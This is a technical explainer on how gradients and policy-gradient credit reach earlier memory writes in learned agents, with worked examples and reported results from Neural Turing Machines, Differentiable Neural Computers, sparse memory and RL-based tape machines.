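# Gradient flow through differentiable and non-differentiable memory in learned agents

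## How a later result can train an earlier memory write

An agent with memory is a program that saves information and uses it later. For example, a robot's recurrent network carries a vector from each time step to the next, and a chatbot saves a line about its user to a text file and loads the file a week later. In both cases, a *write* changes what the agent has kept, the *store* is the place outside the current computation where the agent keeps it, and a *read* later brings the content back into the computation.

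*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) sorts the memory stores of language-model agents by where the content persists: in the text the model is currently processing, in the model's internal activations, in an external file or database, or in weights that keep changing after deployment. A cache of activations counts as activation memory on any hardware, even if an engineer moves it to disk, because only the original model can process it. The paper also sorts agents by what controls their writes and reads. A designer can fix the rule in advance, the language model can decide case by case, or training on feedback can shape the decisions.

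Training adjusts an agent's parameters, the numbers that determine what it does, to improve a score, which is either a *loss* (lower is better) or a *reward* (higher is better). *Credit assignment* is the part of learning that determines which earlier computations change because of a later loss or reward. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Weber, Heess and colleagues, 2019) describes it as working out how individual parameters or units affect the value of the objective. Memory makes this harder because a write has no value until a later read uses it. *Leto* (2026), which describes a memory system for agents that work across many sessions, separates deciding what to memorize when a session ends from deciding what to show the agent when a request arrives. Future requests are unknown when a session ends, so a memory's usefulness can only be predicted. Feedback from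 later sessions then updates an index that guides what the system serves next. A later success can therefore improve how an agent reads without changing how it writes.

Whether the gradient of a later loss can reach an earlier memory write depends on whether the memory is differentiable. A *differentiable memory* is a store whose writes and reads are smooth functions, so a program can compute the derivative of a later loss with respect to a write. A *non-differentiable memory* is a store that training takes no derivative through, either because access is discrete (a file exists or it doesn't) or because the designers blocked the gradient.

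### Information forward, credit backward

In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling describe a cart that has to drive from an unloading station to a loading station and back, but cannot sense whether it is carrying a load. One bit of external memory is enough. The cart sets the bit at the unloading station and drives right while the bit is set. At the loading station it clears the bit, then drives left until it reaches the unloading station and receives the reward.

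The bit has to retain information so that an observation at the loading station affects every step of the return trip, even though the places along the way look the same in both directions. The learning rule also has to assign credit to earlier actions, so that a reward at the end of the trip makes the cart more likely to clear the bit at the right place next time. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) say that a lifelong learning agent should retain information and retrieve it when it is relevant, and should also assign credit to past actions whose consequences come only after long delays.

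An agent can use a memory without learning what to write to it. If a programmer writes the rule "set the bit at the unloading station", the bit works, but no reward ever changes the rule. Conversely, some training methods give credit to every write in a successful run, including writes that the agent never read.

### One write and two charges

Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines*, use the word *controller* for the part of a system that learns and that operates the memory. Take the smallest controller with anything to learn. It has a single parameter $w$. It receives an input $x = 2$, writes $m = w \cdot x$ to a store and at once pays a write cost of $m^2/4$. Four steps later it reads $m$ back and pays $(m-6)^2/2$, a charge that vanishes when the store holds 6. The write cost stands in for whatever makes writing expensive in a real system, such as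 limited space or a token budget. The total loss is

$$L(w) = \frac{m^2}{4} + \frac{(m-6)^2}{2}, \qquad m = wx.$$

The *gradient* of the loss is its slope with respect to the parameter, or the list of slopes if there are many parameters. *Gradient descent* moves the parameter a little way downhill, again and again:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{dL}{dw},$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. To find the slope one needs the *chain rule*, by which the slope of a chain of operations is the product of the slopes of its links. Here $w$ affects $m$, and $m$ affects both charges:

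$$\frac{dL}{dw} = \frac{dm}{dw}\left(\frac{m}{2} + (m-6)\right) = x\left(\frac{m}{2} + (m-6)\right).$$

At $w = 1$ the store holds 2. The write cost contributes $2 \times 1 = 2$ to the gradient and the later charge contributes $2 \times (-4) = -8$, so the gradient is $2 - 8 = -6$. Because the gradient is negative, increasing $w$ lowers the loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, $w$ goes from 1 to 1.6, then 1.84, then 1.936, and settles at 2. The store then holds 4, which is between the 6 that minimizes the later charge and the 0 that minimizes the write cost, and the total loss has fallen from 9 to 6.

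All the pressure to write more comes from the $-8$, which originates four steps after the write.

### Backpropagation through time

*Backpropagation* applies the chain rule to a network with many operations. The program runs forward and stores the intermediate values, then works backward from the loss, multiplying slopes as it goes. *Backpropagation through time* does the same for a computation that repeats. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (Lipton, Berkowitz and Elkan, 2015) describes it as unrolling the recurrent network into a deep network with one layer per time step, all sharing the same weights, and then backpropagating through all the layers.

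Tallec and Ollivier (2017), in *Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time*, write the procedure compactly. Let $s_t$ be the state at time $t$, store included, let $\theta$ be the parameters and let $\ell_t$ be the loss at time $t$. Write $\delta_t$ for the derivative of the total loss with respect to the state $s_t$. Then

$$\delta_t = \frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial s_t} + \delta_{t+1}\,\frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial s_t}, \qquad \frac{dL}{d\theta} = \sum_t \delta_t\,\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial \theta}.$$

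We compute the first equation backward from the last step. At each step, we multiply the gradient from the next step by the derivative of the next state with respect to the current one, then add the gradient of the current step's loss with respect to the current state. In the second equation, $\partial s_t/\partial \theta$ covers only the direct effect of the parameters at step $t$, with the previous state held fixed.

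In the example, the write happens at step 1 and the later charge at step 5, where $\delta_5 = m - 6 = -4$. The store copies its content unchanged from step to step, so each slope $\partial s_{t+1}/\partial s_t$ equals 1 and the gradient is still $-4$ at steps 4, 3 and 2. At step 1, adding the slope of the write cost, $+1$, gives $-3$. Multiplying by $x = 2$ gives $-6$, as before.

This result depends on the slopes being 1. Suppose the store halves its content at every step, so that the read returns only $m/16$. The later charge now contributes about $-0.73$ to the gradient instead of $-8$, the total becomes about $+1.27$, and training shrinks the write until $m$ is about 0.74. The gradient correctly reflects that the store loses content and that writing therefore helps less. But the product of the slopes shrinks exponentially with the delay (or grows exponentially, if the slopes exceed 1),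 and Lipton and colleagues explain that this made long delays hard for early recurrent networks. The long short-term memory network, introduced in 1997, addresses this with an internal cell that connects to itself across time with a fixed weight of one, like the copying store in the example.

There is also the expense. The backward pass needs the stored history of inputs and activations, and on a very long sequence the program must process everything before it can make a single update. The usual remedy is *truncated* backpropagation through time. Tallec and Ollivier define it by a small change to the equation above: every $L$ steps, drop the term that comes from the future,

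$$\hat\delta_t = \frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial s_t} \quad \text{if } t \text{ is a multiple of } L,$$

and leave the other steps as they were. The number $L$, the number of steps over which gradients travel back before the program drops them, is the *truncation window*. In the usual practice the state itself carries on from one block to the next, so information about the distant past can still be present in the store, and later steps can still use it.

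With $L = 5$, the write at step 1 and the charge at step 5 fall in the same block, and the gradient is $-6$. With $L = 4$, a block ends at step 4, the $-4$ cannot cross that boundary, and the gradient is $+2$. Under this scheme, a window longer than the delay does not guarantee that the gradient reaches the write. If $L = 5$ but the write is at step 3 and the charge is at step 7, the boundary at step 5 falls between them. The *credit horizon* is the longest delay between a write and a loss or reward that can still change how the agent trains such writes. Truncation shortens the credit horizon without changing the span of the store, which biases training toward short-term effects.

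### Cutting the path on purpose

Truncation is a special case of the *stop-gradient*, an instruction that passes a value forward unchanged but makes the program treat it as a constant when computing gradients. The documentation of JAX, a numerical computing library that differentiates programs automatically, illustrates this with the square of 3. The result is 9 with or without a stop-gradient around the 3, but the derivative is 6 without it and 0 with it. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017) defines the stop-gradient the same way, as the identity in the forward computation with zero partial derivatives.

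A more exact account comes from Shen, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads*. Write the loss as a function of two copies of the parameter, one for the places outside any stop-gradient and one for the places inside. Evaluate with both copies equal, but differentiate with respect to the first copy only. For the memory cell, with a stop-gradient on the value that the read returns, the two-copy loss is

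$$\mathcal{O}(w_1, w_2) = \frac{(w_1 x)^2}{4} + \frac{(w_2 x - 6)^2}{2}.$$

Its derivative in $w_1$ at $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ is $+2$. Shen and colleagues call such an update direction a *semi-gradient*. The weights stop changing where the semi-gradient is zero, which may not be where the loss is smallest.

With that path cut, the semi-gradient at any $w$ is $2w$, so gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 takes the parameter from 1 to 0.8 to 0.64 and on down to $w = 0$, where the agent stops writing. Meanwhile, the total loss rises from 9 to 18. All of the increase comes from the later loss, which training no longer connects to the write. At the start, with $w = 1$, an observer could not tell the cut cell from the uncut cell by watching a single run, because both store a 2, read a 2 and have a total loss of 9.

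With the gradient path cut, $w$ falls to zero in this example only because writing carries a penalty. Without that penalty, the semi-gradient is zero everywhere and $w$ stays at 1, so training neither improves nor removes the write. The read can still learn if it has its own parameter, $v$, which makes the later loss $(vm - 6)^2/2$. The stop-gradient blocks credit to $w$ but not to $v$. With the store holding 2, training raises $v$ from 1 to 3, where the later loss is zero. Training the read can therefore compensate for an untrained write, provided the store holds the necessary information in some form. If the controller had saved the wrong one of two numbers, no value of $v$ would recover the right one.

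A stop-gradient can also serve purposes other than saving compute. It is standard in temporal-difference learning, which trains predictions of future reward against the model's own later predictions. Shen and colleagues also show that in MeanFlow, a training objective for models that generate samples in few steps, the correct solution is a stationary point of training only with the stop-gradient.

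Training can also pass a gradient through an operation that has no real gradient. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* does this when it replaces a network's output with the nearest entry in a learned table, copying the gradient from the lookup's output to its input unchanged. If the same method is applied to a store that rounds $m$ to the nearest whole number, the controller at $w = 1$ again receives $-6$, although the true slope of rounding is zero almost everywhere. So "non-differentiable" describes a choice about training at least as much as a property of the store.

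### The policy gradient

Most text files and databases provide neither a true derivative nor an invented substitute, but writes to them can still be trained. The controller chooses its write at random, and training makes choices that lead to a low loss more likely. This method is called the *policy gradient*. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced REINFORCE, the oldest version still in wide use.

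Suppose the controller draws $m$ from a probability distribution $p(m; w)$. Training now aims at the expected loss $\mathbb{E}[L(m)]$. Because $dp/dw = p \cdot d(\log p)/dw$, the derivative of the expectation is itself an expectation, one that a program can estimate from samples:

$$\frac{d}{dw}\,\mathbb{E}[L(m)] = \mathbb{E}\!\left[L(m)\,\frac{d}{dw}\log p(m; w)\right].$$

The only derivative on the right involves the probability of the controller's own choice, and the loss enters as a number. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) points out that the formula therefore holds even when the loss is a discontinuous function of the sample or the sample is discrete. This means a file system, a search engine or a person can sit between the controller's choice and the loss.

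For the memory cell at $w = 1$, let the write $m$ come from a normal distribution with mean $\mu = wx = 2$ and standard deviation $\sigma = 1$. Williams derives $(m - \mu)/\sigma^2$ as the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the mean. The mean changes with $w$ at a rate of $x = 2$. Two example draws are $m = 3$ and $m = 1$, one standard deviation above and below the mean.

| | $m = 3$ | $m = 1$ | Average |
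|---|---|---|---|
| Write cost | 2.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Later charge | 4.5 | 12.5 | 8.5 |
| Total loss | 6.75 | 12.75 | 9.75 |
| Derivative of the log-probability with respect to $w$ | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Policy-gradient estimate | +13.5 | −25.5 | −6 |
| The same, after subtracting 9.75 from the loss | −6 | −6 | −6 |

The average is $-6$, the same gradient that backpropagation through the store gives. The average over the whole normal distribution is also $-6$.

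The draw $m = 3$ was the better of the two, but its estimate of $+13.5$ pushes $w$ down, away from 3. Because every loss here is positive, each update makes the drawn value less likely, and learning happens only because the push is stronger for the worse draw. Across the full distribution, the estimates have a standard deviation of about 24 around their mean of $-6$, so reducing the standard error of the average to 1 takes nearly 600 draws.

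Subtracting a *baseline* from the loss reduces the noise in the estimates. A baseline is a reference value that does not depend on the draw, so subtracting it leaves the average estimate unchanged. The expected loss is a natural choice, and in the last row of the table it brings both estimates to exactly $-6$, though this exact agreement is a coincidence of the two draws. Over the whole distribution, the standard deviation drops to a little under 10, and about 95 draws give the same accuracy as 600 without the baseline. If the store passes derivatives, a better method is to write the random draw as $m = \mu + \sigma z$, with $z$ from a fixed distribution, and differentiate through it. The two draws then give $-3$ and $-9$, the standard deviation is 3, and nine draws are enough for the same accuracy. Schulman and colleagues report the same ordering as a general tendency, but caution that differentiating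 through the draw also becomes noisy when the loss is a very rough function of the sample, as it often is over long time series.

A system can use both routes at once. Schulman and colleagues derive a general formula that sums their contributions to the gradient of the expected cost. Each random choice contributes the derivative of its log-probability times the downstream costs, and each differentiable path contributes an ordinary chain-rule term. Zaremba and Sutskever combined the two in a memory that uses REINFORCE to learn where to write and backpropagation to learn what to write.

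The noise gets worse with many writes. An agent typically collects one complete sampled run of a task, a *rollout*, and receives one score at the end. REINFORCE then multiplies that score by the sum of the log-probability derivatives over all steps. Williams found this version especially slow, which he attributed to its spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times. Suppose an agent makes ten writes and a read uses only one. The other nine receive the same multiplier. If they have no effect on the score, their contributions cancel over many rollouts but add noise to each one. *Learning What to Remember* (2026) addresses this problem in an agent that repeatedly rewrites a bounded memory text. It compares how the memory from just before each rewrite and the memory from just after it perform on later inputs, so that a rewrite earns credit only for what it added.

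The policy gradient also has a credit horizon. It can assign credit across any memory store, but it counts only the costs that fall inside the rollout. If the rollout ends at step 3, the two draws in the example include only their write costs, 2.25 and 0.25. The estimates become $+4.5$ and $-0.5$, and their average is $+2$, the same value that the stop-gradient produced. The agent again learns to write nothing, even though the program contains no stop-gradient.

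### Agent or environment

Engineers place the boundary between an agent and its memory in different places. Peshkin and colleagues treat the cart's memory bit as an input to the inner learner, like the cart's observations of the world, but also call the learner and its bits together "the entire agent". *The act of remembering* (2020) defines an external memory as a set of memory states together with the writing actions that change them, and attaches it to the environment. The agent still only performs actions and receives observations and rewards. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) count features of the surroundings as memory when seeing them lets an agent need less capacity of its own. In their experiments, this happens without anyone designing the agent to exploit it.

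Credit assignment suggests another place to draw the line between agent and environment. Two cells with the same store and the same starting parameter behave identically on the first run. In one, training propagates the later loss back to the write, and the write grows until it is useful to the read. In the other, only the penalty for writing affects what the controller learns to store. If training credits writes to one store for their later effects, but not writes to another, is the first store part of the agent and the second part of its environment?

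## Neural Turing Machines with continuous and with discrete access

Between 2014 and 2016, several research groups gave neural networks a separate memory and trained them to write to it. Most of this work started from the Neural Turing Machine (NTM), which Graves, Wayne and Danihelka built at Google DeepMind and described in *Neural Turing Machines* (2014). Their diagram puts the memory inside the dashed line that separates the machine from the outside world. A year later, Zaremba and Sutskever built a closely related model, the RL-NTM, and classed its memory tape as an interface, like a database or a search engine.

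An NTM reads and writes every memory cell at once, most with very small weights, so the derivative of a later loss reaches both the content and the location of a write. The RL-NTM's controller instead samples a single position on a tape, so only the content of a write receives a derivative.

### Blurred reads and writes

The NTM's store is a matrix of $N$ rows that each hold a short vector. In the 2014 experiments it had 128 rows of 20 numbers. At each time step the controller outputs settings for its *heads*, the parts that do the reading and writing. Every head has a *weighting* $w_t$, a list of $N$ non-negative numbers that sum to 1, which fixes how strongly the head acts on each row. A read returns the weighted sum of the rows:

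$$r_t = \sum_i w^r_t(i)\,M_t(i).$$

With weight 0.9 on one row and 0.1 on another, the result is a mixture of the two rows in those proportions.

A write erases and then adds. The controller outputs an erase vector $e_t$, with entries between 0 and 1, and an add vector $a_t$. Each row then changes to

$$M_t(i) = M_{t-1}(i)\,\bigl(1 - w^w_t(i)\,e_t\bigr) + w^w_t(i)\,a_t,$$

where the products run entry by entry. Suppose an entry holds 4, the write weight on its row is 0.5, the erase value is 1 and the value to add is 10. Half of the 4 survives, half of the 10 arrives, and the entry becomes 7.

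The weightings come from two addressing methods. To find a row by content, the controller outputs a key vector $k_t$ and a strength $\beta_t$. The machine measures the similarity $K$ between the key and every row (the cosine of the angle between them) and turns the scores into weights:

$$w^c_t(i) = \frac{\exp\bigl(\beta_t K[k_t, M_t(i)]\bigr)}{\sum_j \exp\bigl(\beta_t K[k_t, M_t(j)]\bigr)}.$$

If memory has two rows, one with similarity 1 and the other with similarity 0, a strength of 1 gives the matching row a weight of 0.73, and a strength of 5 gives it 0.99.

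Content lookup is enough when the controller can produce part of what it is looking for. It is a poor fit for a variable in an arithmetic problem, which may hold any value and needs an address that doesn't depend on that value. So the NTM can also move by position. A gate blends the content weighting with the head's weighting from the previous step. The machine then rotates the blend by a small shift, such as one row forward, which lets a head step through the memory in order. An imprecise shift spreads the focus. If the controller puts weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 on moving back, staying and moving forward, a weighting on a single row spreads over three. A final sharpening step raises each weight to a power and rescales. With a power of 2, the middle weight rises from 0.8 to 0.97.

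All of these steps are smooth functions, so backpropagation through time can carry gradients through the whole machine. Graves and colleagues trained it on pairs of inputs and correct outputs, and computed the loss only on the outputs. They reset the memory at the start of every sequence, so a write and any read of it fell within one training example.

### The gradient that reaches a write

The two equations for reading and writing determine how much credit an added value gets from a later read. Follow one entry of one row. The write puts $w^w(i)\,a$ into the row. Every later write $s$ multiplies the row's content by $1 - w^w_s(i)\,e_s$ and adds something that doesn't depend directly on $a$. The read then multiplies what remains by its own weight. Holding the weightings and erase vectors fixed and summing over rows,

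$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial a} = \sum_i w^w(i)\,\Bigl[\prod_s \bigl(1 - w^w_s(i)\,e_s\bigr)\Bigr]\,w^r(i),$$

where $s$ runs over the writes between the original write and the read. For a single row, that is the write weight, times the product of one minus each later erasure, times the read weight.

Suppose the write weight is 0.8, one later write erases half of the row, and the read weight is 0.9. The gradient of the value read with respect to the added value is $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.36$. After three half-erasures it is $0.8 \times 0.125 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. If the later loss has a slope of $-4$ with respect to the value read, the added value receives a gradient of $-1.44$ in the first case and $-0.36$ in the second. As with the halving store earlier, the gradient shrinks in proportion to the content, and only 36% or 9% of the added value reaches the read.

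The formula does not include the delay, so a row that no head writes to for a thousand steps contributes a factor of 1, like the copying store in the earlier memory cell. Sharp weightings protect old writes, because a blurred weighting also erases a little of other rows. If a write head is set to erase fully and leaves a stray weight of 0.01 on a row at every step, that row's content and its gradient fall to 37% after a hundred steps.

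Credit also reaches the erase vector and the choice of row. Differentiating the write equation gives

$$\frac{\partial M_t(i)}{\partial e_t} = -\,w^w_t(i)\,M_{t-1}(i), \qquad \frac{\partial M_t(i)}{\partial w^w_t(i)} = a_t - e_t\,M_{t-1}(i).$$

The first expression pushes the erase value down if a later loss would have been lower with the old content intact. The second expression trains where to write. For example, writing the value 1 to two empty one-number cells with weights 0.8 and 0.2 stores 0.8 in the first cell and 0.2 in the second. A later read with weights 0.9 and 0.1 returns $0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74$, when the correct answer is 1. Shifting 0.1 of the write weight from the second cell to the first would raise the result to 0.82. Gradient descent therefore moves the write toward the cell that the later read weights more heavily, and likewise moves the read toward the cell that received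 most of the write.

Sharp focus makes it harder for a head to learn to select a different row. The slope of a softmax weight $w$ with respect to its own score is $w(1-w)$, which is 0.16 at a weight of 0.8 and about 0.01 at 0.99. A head focused on one row keeps that row's content largely separate from the others, but a small change in its scores barely changes its weights, so training has only a small gradient with which to correct a wrong choice of row.

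The formula covers only the direct path. Changing an added value can also change which row a later read finds, because the machine compares keys with the rows' contents. What the controller reads also affects the keys it outputs afterward. Backpropagation through time sums the gradient contributions from all of these paths.

### What the NTM learned to write

In the copy task, the network receives a sequence of random eight-bit vectors and must then reproduce it with no further input. Graves and colleagues trained on sequences of 1 to 20 vectors and compared the NTM with a long short-term memory network (LSTM) without external memory. The NTM learned much faster, and after training it copied sequences of 30 and 50 vectors with few mistakes. At length 120, close to the limit of its 128 rows, it duplicated one vector, which shifted every later vector one step out of place. The LSTM, which had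 about 1.35 million parameters compared with 17,000 for the smaller NTM, failed quickly beyond length 20.

Traces of the memory suggest why the two differ. The NTM wrote each vector to the next row, jumped back to the start at the delimiter, and read the same rows in the same order. The training data did not specify this procedure, and the loss only compared outputs with targets. The NTM learned where to write entirely from gradients that passed back through the reads.

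Associative recall is a better test of whether the network can learn to write in a way that suits a later read. The network receives a list of two to six items, each made of three six-bit vectors, then one of them again as a query, and must output the item that followed it in the list. The NTM reached a loss near zero within about 30,000 training sequences, whereas the LSTM had not reached zero after a million. With a feedforward controller, the NTM was nearly perfect on lists of 12 items, twice the longest in training, and its average loss at 15 items was still below one bit per sequence.

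At the delimiter after each item, the controller wrote an extra vector that was a compressed summary of the item it had just received. When the query came, it computed the same summary again, used it as a key to find the matching row, and shifted one row forward to the start of the next item. The summary helps the output only if a query arrives later, so the controller can only have learned to write it from the later loss. Graves and colleagues reconstructed this procedure by inspecting the memory, so it is an interpretation, though a well-supported one.

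They found something similar in a sorting task, where the network receives 20 vectors with priorities and has to return the top 16 in order. The network wrote each vector to a location that was close to a linear function of its priority and then read the rows in sequence, so the sorting happened during writing. When the network had to output a sequence a given number of times, it handled longer sequences than it had trained on, but beyond eleven repetitions it no longer stopped at the right point.

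### Allocation and temporal links

Graves, Wayne and colleagues introduced the *Differentiable Neural Computer* (DNC) in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (2016) to repair several faults of the NTM, while keeping its blurred reads and erase-and-add write. An NTM has nothing to stop one block of stored data from overlapping another, and no way to mark a row as free for reuse. It also loses the order of its writes whenever a head jumps.

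To manage free space, the DNC tracks a *usage* number between 0 and 1 for each row. Writing to a row raises its usage. After a read, the controller can open a *free gate* that lowers it again. Before each write the machine sorts the rows from least to most used and computes an allocation weighting. With $u_1 \le u_2 \le \dots$ as the sorted usages, the $j$-th row gets

$$(1 - u_j)\,\prod_{i<j} u_i.$$

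For usages of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the weights are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.005, so almost all of the write goes to the emptiest row. The controller blends this weighting with a content lookup and can scale down the whole write with a gate. Closing the gate makes every erasure factor in the gradient formula equal to 1, which preserves both the stored content and the gradient passing back through it.

The sorting step isn't smooth, because the order flips and the weighting jumps where two usage values cross. Graves and colleagues ignored these jumps when they computed gradients, judging that they did not matter for learning, so even the differentiable neural computer is trained with gradients that differ slightly from the true derivative.

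The DNC records the order of its writes in a *link matrix* $L$, where $L[i,j]$ is close to 1 if the machine wrote to row $i$ right after row $j$. Multiplying a weighting by $L$ moves the focus to the row the machine wrote to next, and multiplying by the transpose moves it to the row written just before. Each read head mixes content lookup with these forward and backward moves.

A small experiment shows that a network can also learn when to discard stored content. The DNC had to copy a series of sequences, 50 vectors in all, with only ten rows of memory. It learned to open the free gates while reading, which released each row as soon as its content was no longer needed, and then wrote the next sequence into the same rows.

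The main experiments used several kinds of training signal:

| Task | Training signal | DNC result |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about short stories | Correct answers | 3.8% error |
| Following a route on the London Underground | Correct answers, with a curriculum | 98.8% correct |
| Finding a shortest path on the Underground | Moves of an optimal planner, with a curriculum | 55.3% correct |
| Inferring a relation in a family tree | Correct answers, with a curriculum | 81.8% correct |
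| Block puzzle | Reward, with a curriculum | Completed the curriculum, which the LSTM did not |

The stories come from bAbI, a synthetic set of 20 question types. In a typical story, John is in the playground and picks up the football, and the question is where the football is. The best earlier network trained jointly on all types had an error of 7.5%. The DNC's error was 3.8%, but that was the best of 20 training runs. Rae, Hunt and colleagues (2016), in *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes*, trained DNCs from 15 random starting points and got a mean error of 12.8%, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. Their best run reached 5.2%. The architecture could learn good writes for these stories, but not reliably.

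For the graph tasks, the network trained on random graphs, each given as a list of connections in random order, and was then tested on the Underground map or the family tree without further training. Training required a *curriculum*, a sequence of increasingly difficult lessons. On the route task, the LSTM never got past the first lesson, where it averaged 37% after almost two million examples, whereas the DNC averaged 98.8% on the last lesson after about one million. Shortest paths were harder because each step changes what the network has to do next. During training, some moves came from the network and some from the planner, but the target was always the planner's next step.

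The block puzzle is the most informative of the five about credit assignment. The network receives up to ten goals, each a set of constraints such as "block 6 below block 2", and cannot move any blocks while the goals arrive. A cue then specifies one goal, and the network starts moving blocks on a three-by-three board. The reward at each step is the number of satisfied constraints, with small penalties for invalid moves and for undoing a finished goal. Training used the policy gradient, with a second DNC that predicted future reward as a baseline.

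Only the block moves are random choices in this setup. Backpropagation through time carries the gradient from those moves through the memory to writes up to about 60 steps earlier. A store can be differentiable even when the agent is trained from reward, as long as the path between the write and the rewarded choice has a derivative.

Graves and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to predict the network's moves from the memory rows that held the chosen goal, using their contents just after the write. It predicted the first move with 89% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing from how often each move occurs. They concluded that the network had made a plan and written it to memory. The result shows that the memory held the first move in a nearly explicit form long before the move happened, but it doesn't establish that the network used that information when it acted. *Differentiable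 neural computers* (Wayne and Graves, 2016), a blog post for general readers, compares the stored goals to subroutines that the machine can run on command.

### The cost of touching every cell

Continuous access takes a lot of computation and memory because every read and write involves all $N$ rows, and a straightforward backward pass needs a copy of the entire matrix from every time step. Rae and colleagues found that training an NTM over 100 steps takes about 30 megabytes with 64 rows and 29 gigabytes with 64,000. With a million rows, they measured 12 seconds for a single forward and backward pass.

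Their alternative, *Sparse Access Memory* (SAM), reads only the $K$ rows most similar to the key, typically four or eight, and sets the other weights to zero. An approximate search index finds these rows without checking the whole memory. SAM writes to the rows the controller just read, to the row that has gone longest without access, or to a mixture of both. Since only a few rows change at each step, the program logs the changes and undoes them during the backward pass instead of storing full copies of the memory. The time for the million-row pass drops to 7 milliseconds, and the 29 gigabytes of memory use drops to 7.8 megabytes.

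With sparse reading, the read weight in the gradient formula is exactly zero for all but $K$ rows, so a write receives no gradient directly from a read that did not retrieve it. The search index carries no gradient either. This did not slow learning on small tasks, although early, unskilled reads could miss useful writes and leave them untrained. Over 30 random starting points, SAM learned to copy about as fast as the blurred models and learned associative recall and sorting faster.

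The savings also made it possible to assign credit over much longer sequences. SAM trained on recall sequences of more than 4,000 steps, with two million rows of memory and without truncating backpropagation, so a loss at the end of a sequence could change a write at the beginning. After training on sequences of up to 10,000 steps, it did much better than chance on sequences of 200,000.

Rae and colleagues also built a sparse version of the DNC, in which they passed no gradient through the link matrices because this was easier to program. The network could still follow the links, but training could not adjust its writes based on how they had shaped those links. Even so, it had the lowest bAbI error of the models they trained, with 2.9% in the best run and 6.4% on average, about half the DNC's 12.8%. The sparse version also differed in other ways, including how it picks rows to overwrite,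 so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the missing gradient. It does show that a network can do well without the gradient through the links, as long as gradient still reaches the stored content.

### Moving the head by policy gradient

Zaremba and Sutskever replaced the Neural Turing Machine's continuous memory access with discrete access for two reasons. Accessing a single cell takes the same time however large the memory is, and search engines and databases accept only discrete commands.

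The RL-NTM has an input tape, a memory tape and an output tape. At each step the controller samples whether to move each of the input and memory heads left, right or not at all, and whether to write an output symbol. The policy gradient trains these three choices, while backpropagation trains the output symbols and the real-valued vector that the controller stores in the current memory cell. Both methods maximize the expected log-probability of the correct outputs.

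When the memory head's position is sampled, each weight in the gradient formula is 0 or 1. The gradient reaches a stored vector undiminished if the head later returns close enough to read its cell and nothing has replaced the content. If the head never returns, the vector receives no gradient.

Zaremba and Sutskever tried an ordinary LSTM controller and a *direct access* controller, which has extra connections that can copy the current input straight into memory or to the output.

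| Task | Needs the memory tape | LSTM controller | Direct access controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the input | No | Solved | Solved |
| Remove repeats from an input with every symbol tripled | No | Solved | Solved |
| Reverse the input | No | Failed | Solved |
| Output two or three copies of the input | No | Failed | Solved |
| Reverse the input when the input head can only move forward | Yes | Failed | Solved |

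In four of the five tasks, the controller can move back and forth over the input and has no memory tape. The evidence for learned writes therefore comes from the task in the last row, where the machine has to store the whole input on its way to the end and then read it back in reverse. It succeeded only with the direct access controller, which has most of the correct write operation built in. The designers acknowledged that this controller suits tasks that rearrange symbols and would not help with many others.

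The RL-NTM also needed a curriculum, without which it solved nothing beyond sequences of about five symbols. Zaremba and Sutskever raised the difficulty by one whenever the error rate fell below 20%, waited at least 100 updates between increases, and always included some of the hardest problems. The model solved each task within 20,000 updates or not at all. It also needed several methods to reduce noise, including a separate LSTM that read the entire input in advance to predict the expected reward.

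The RL-NTM did not solve sorting, long addition (simplified to base 3), or repeated copying with a forward-only input head. It got reasonable results on sorting, but with an ad hoc method that relied heavily on the controller's internal state. The 2014 NTM had learned to sort by choosing where to write. The tapes and the input format differ too much for a strict comparison, but the contrast fits the theory that when the signal about where to write is weak, a network will solve what it can with the memory that backpropagation reaches easily.

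Implementation errors were another problem. The gradient was so noisy that a bug was hard to distinguish from slow learning, and early versions of the RL-NTM did contain bugs. To find them, Zaremba and Sutskever shrank the tasks until there were fewer than ten thousand possible action sequences, then listed them all and computed the expected gradient exactly.

### Soft and hard addressing in one machine

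*Dynamic Neural Turing Machine with Continuous and Discrete Addressing Schemes* (Gulcehre, Chandar and colleagues, 2016) allows a cleaner comparison because it presents one architecture that can run with either kind of access. Each memory row has an address, which is learned during training and then stays fixed, and content, which the controller rewrites as it runs. The soft version uses the blurred weights directly. The discrete version treats them as probabilities. During training, it samples a single row for each access and uses the policy gradient to train the choice. After training, it always takes the most probable row.

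Both versions trained on bAbI, one network per question type, with two kinds of controller. The *gated recurrent unit* (GRU) is a recurrent network much like an LSTM and carries its own state from step to step. The feedforward controller has no state, so anything it is to remember must go through the external memory. Average error rates were:

| Controller | Soft | Discrete |
|---|---|---|
| GRU, one memory access per step | 29.51% | 27.93% |
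| GRU, three memory accesses per step | 24.24% | 21.79% |
| Feedforward | 12.81% | 68.30% |
| Feedforward, with gradual change from soft to discrete | n/a | 37.79% |

With the GRU controller, discrete access performs slightly better. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that some questions require retrieving one fact exactly, which a read that blends several memory cells can't do. But the differences are only about two points, with no measure of spread reported, and the DNC's results on the same stories varied by more than that between runs. With the feedforward controller, discrete access raises the error by 55 points, which is hard to attribute to chance. On the simplest question type, where the answer depends on a single fact, the error rises from 4% to 82%.

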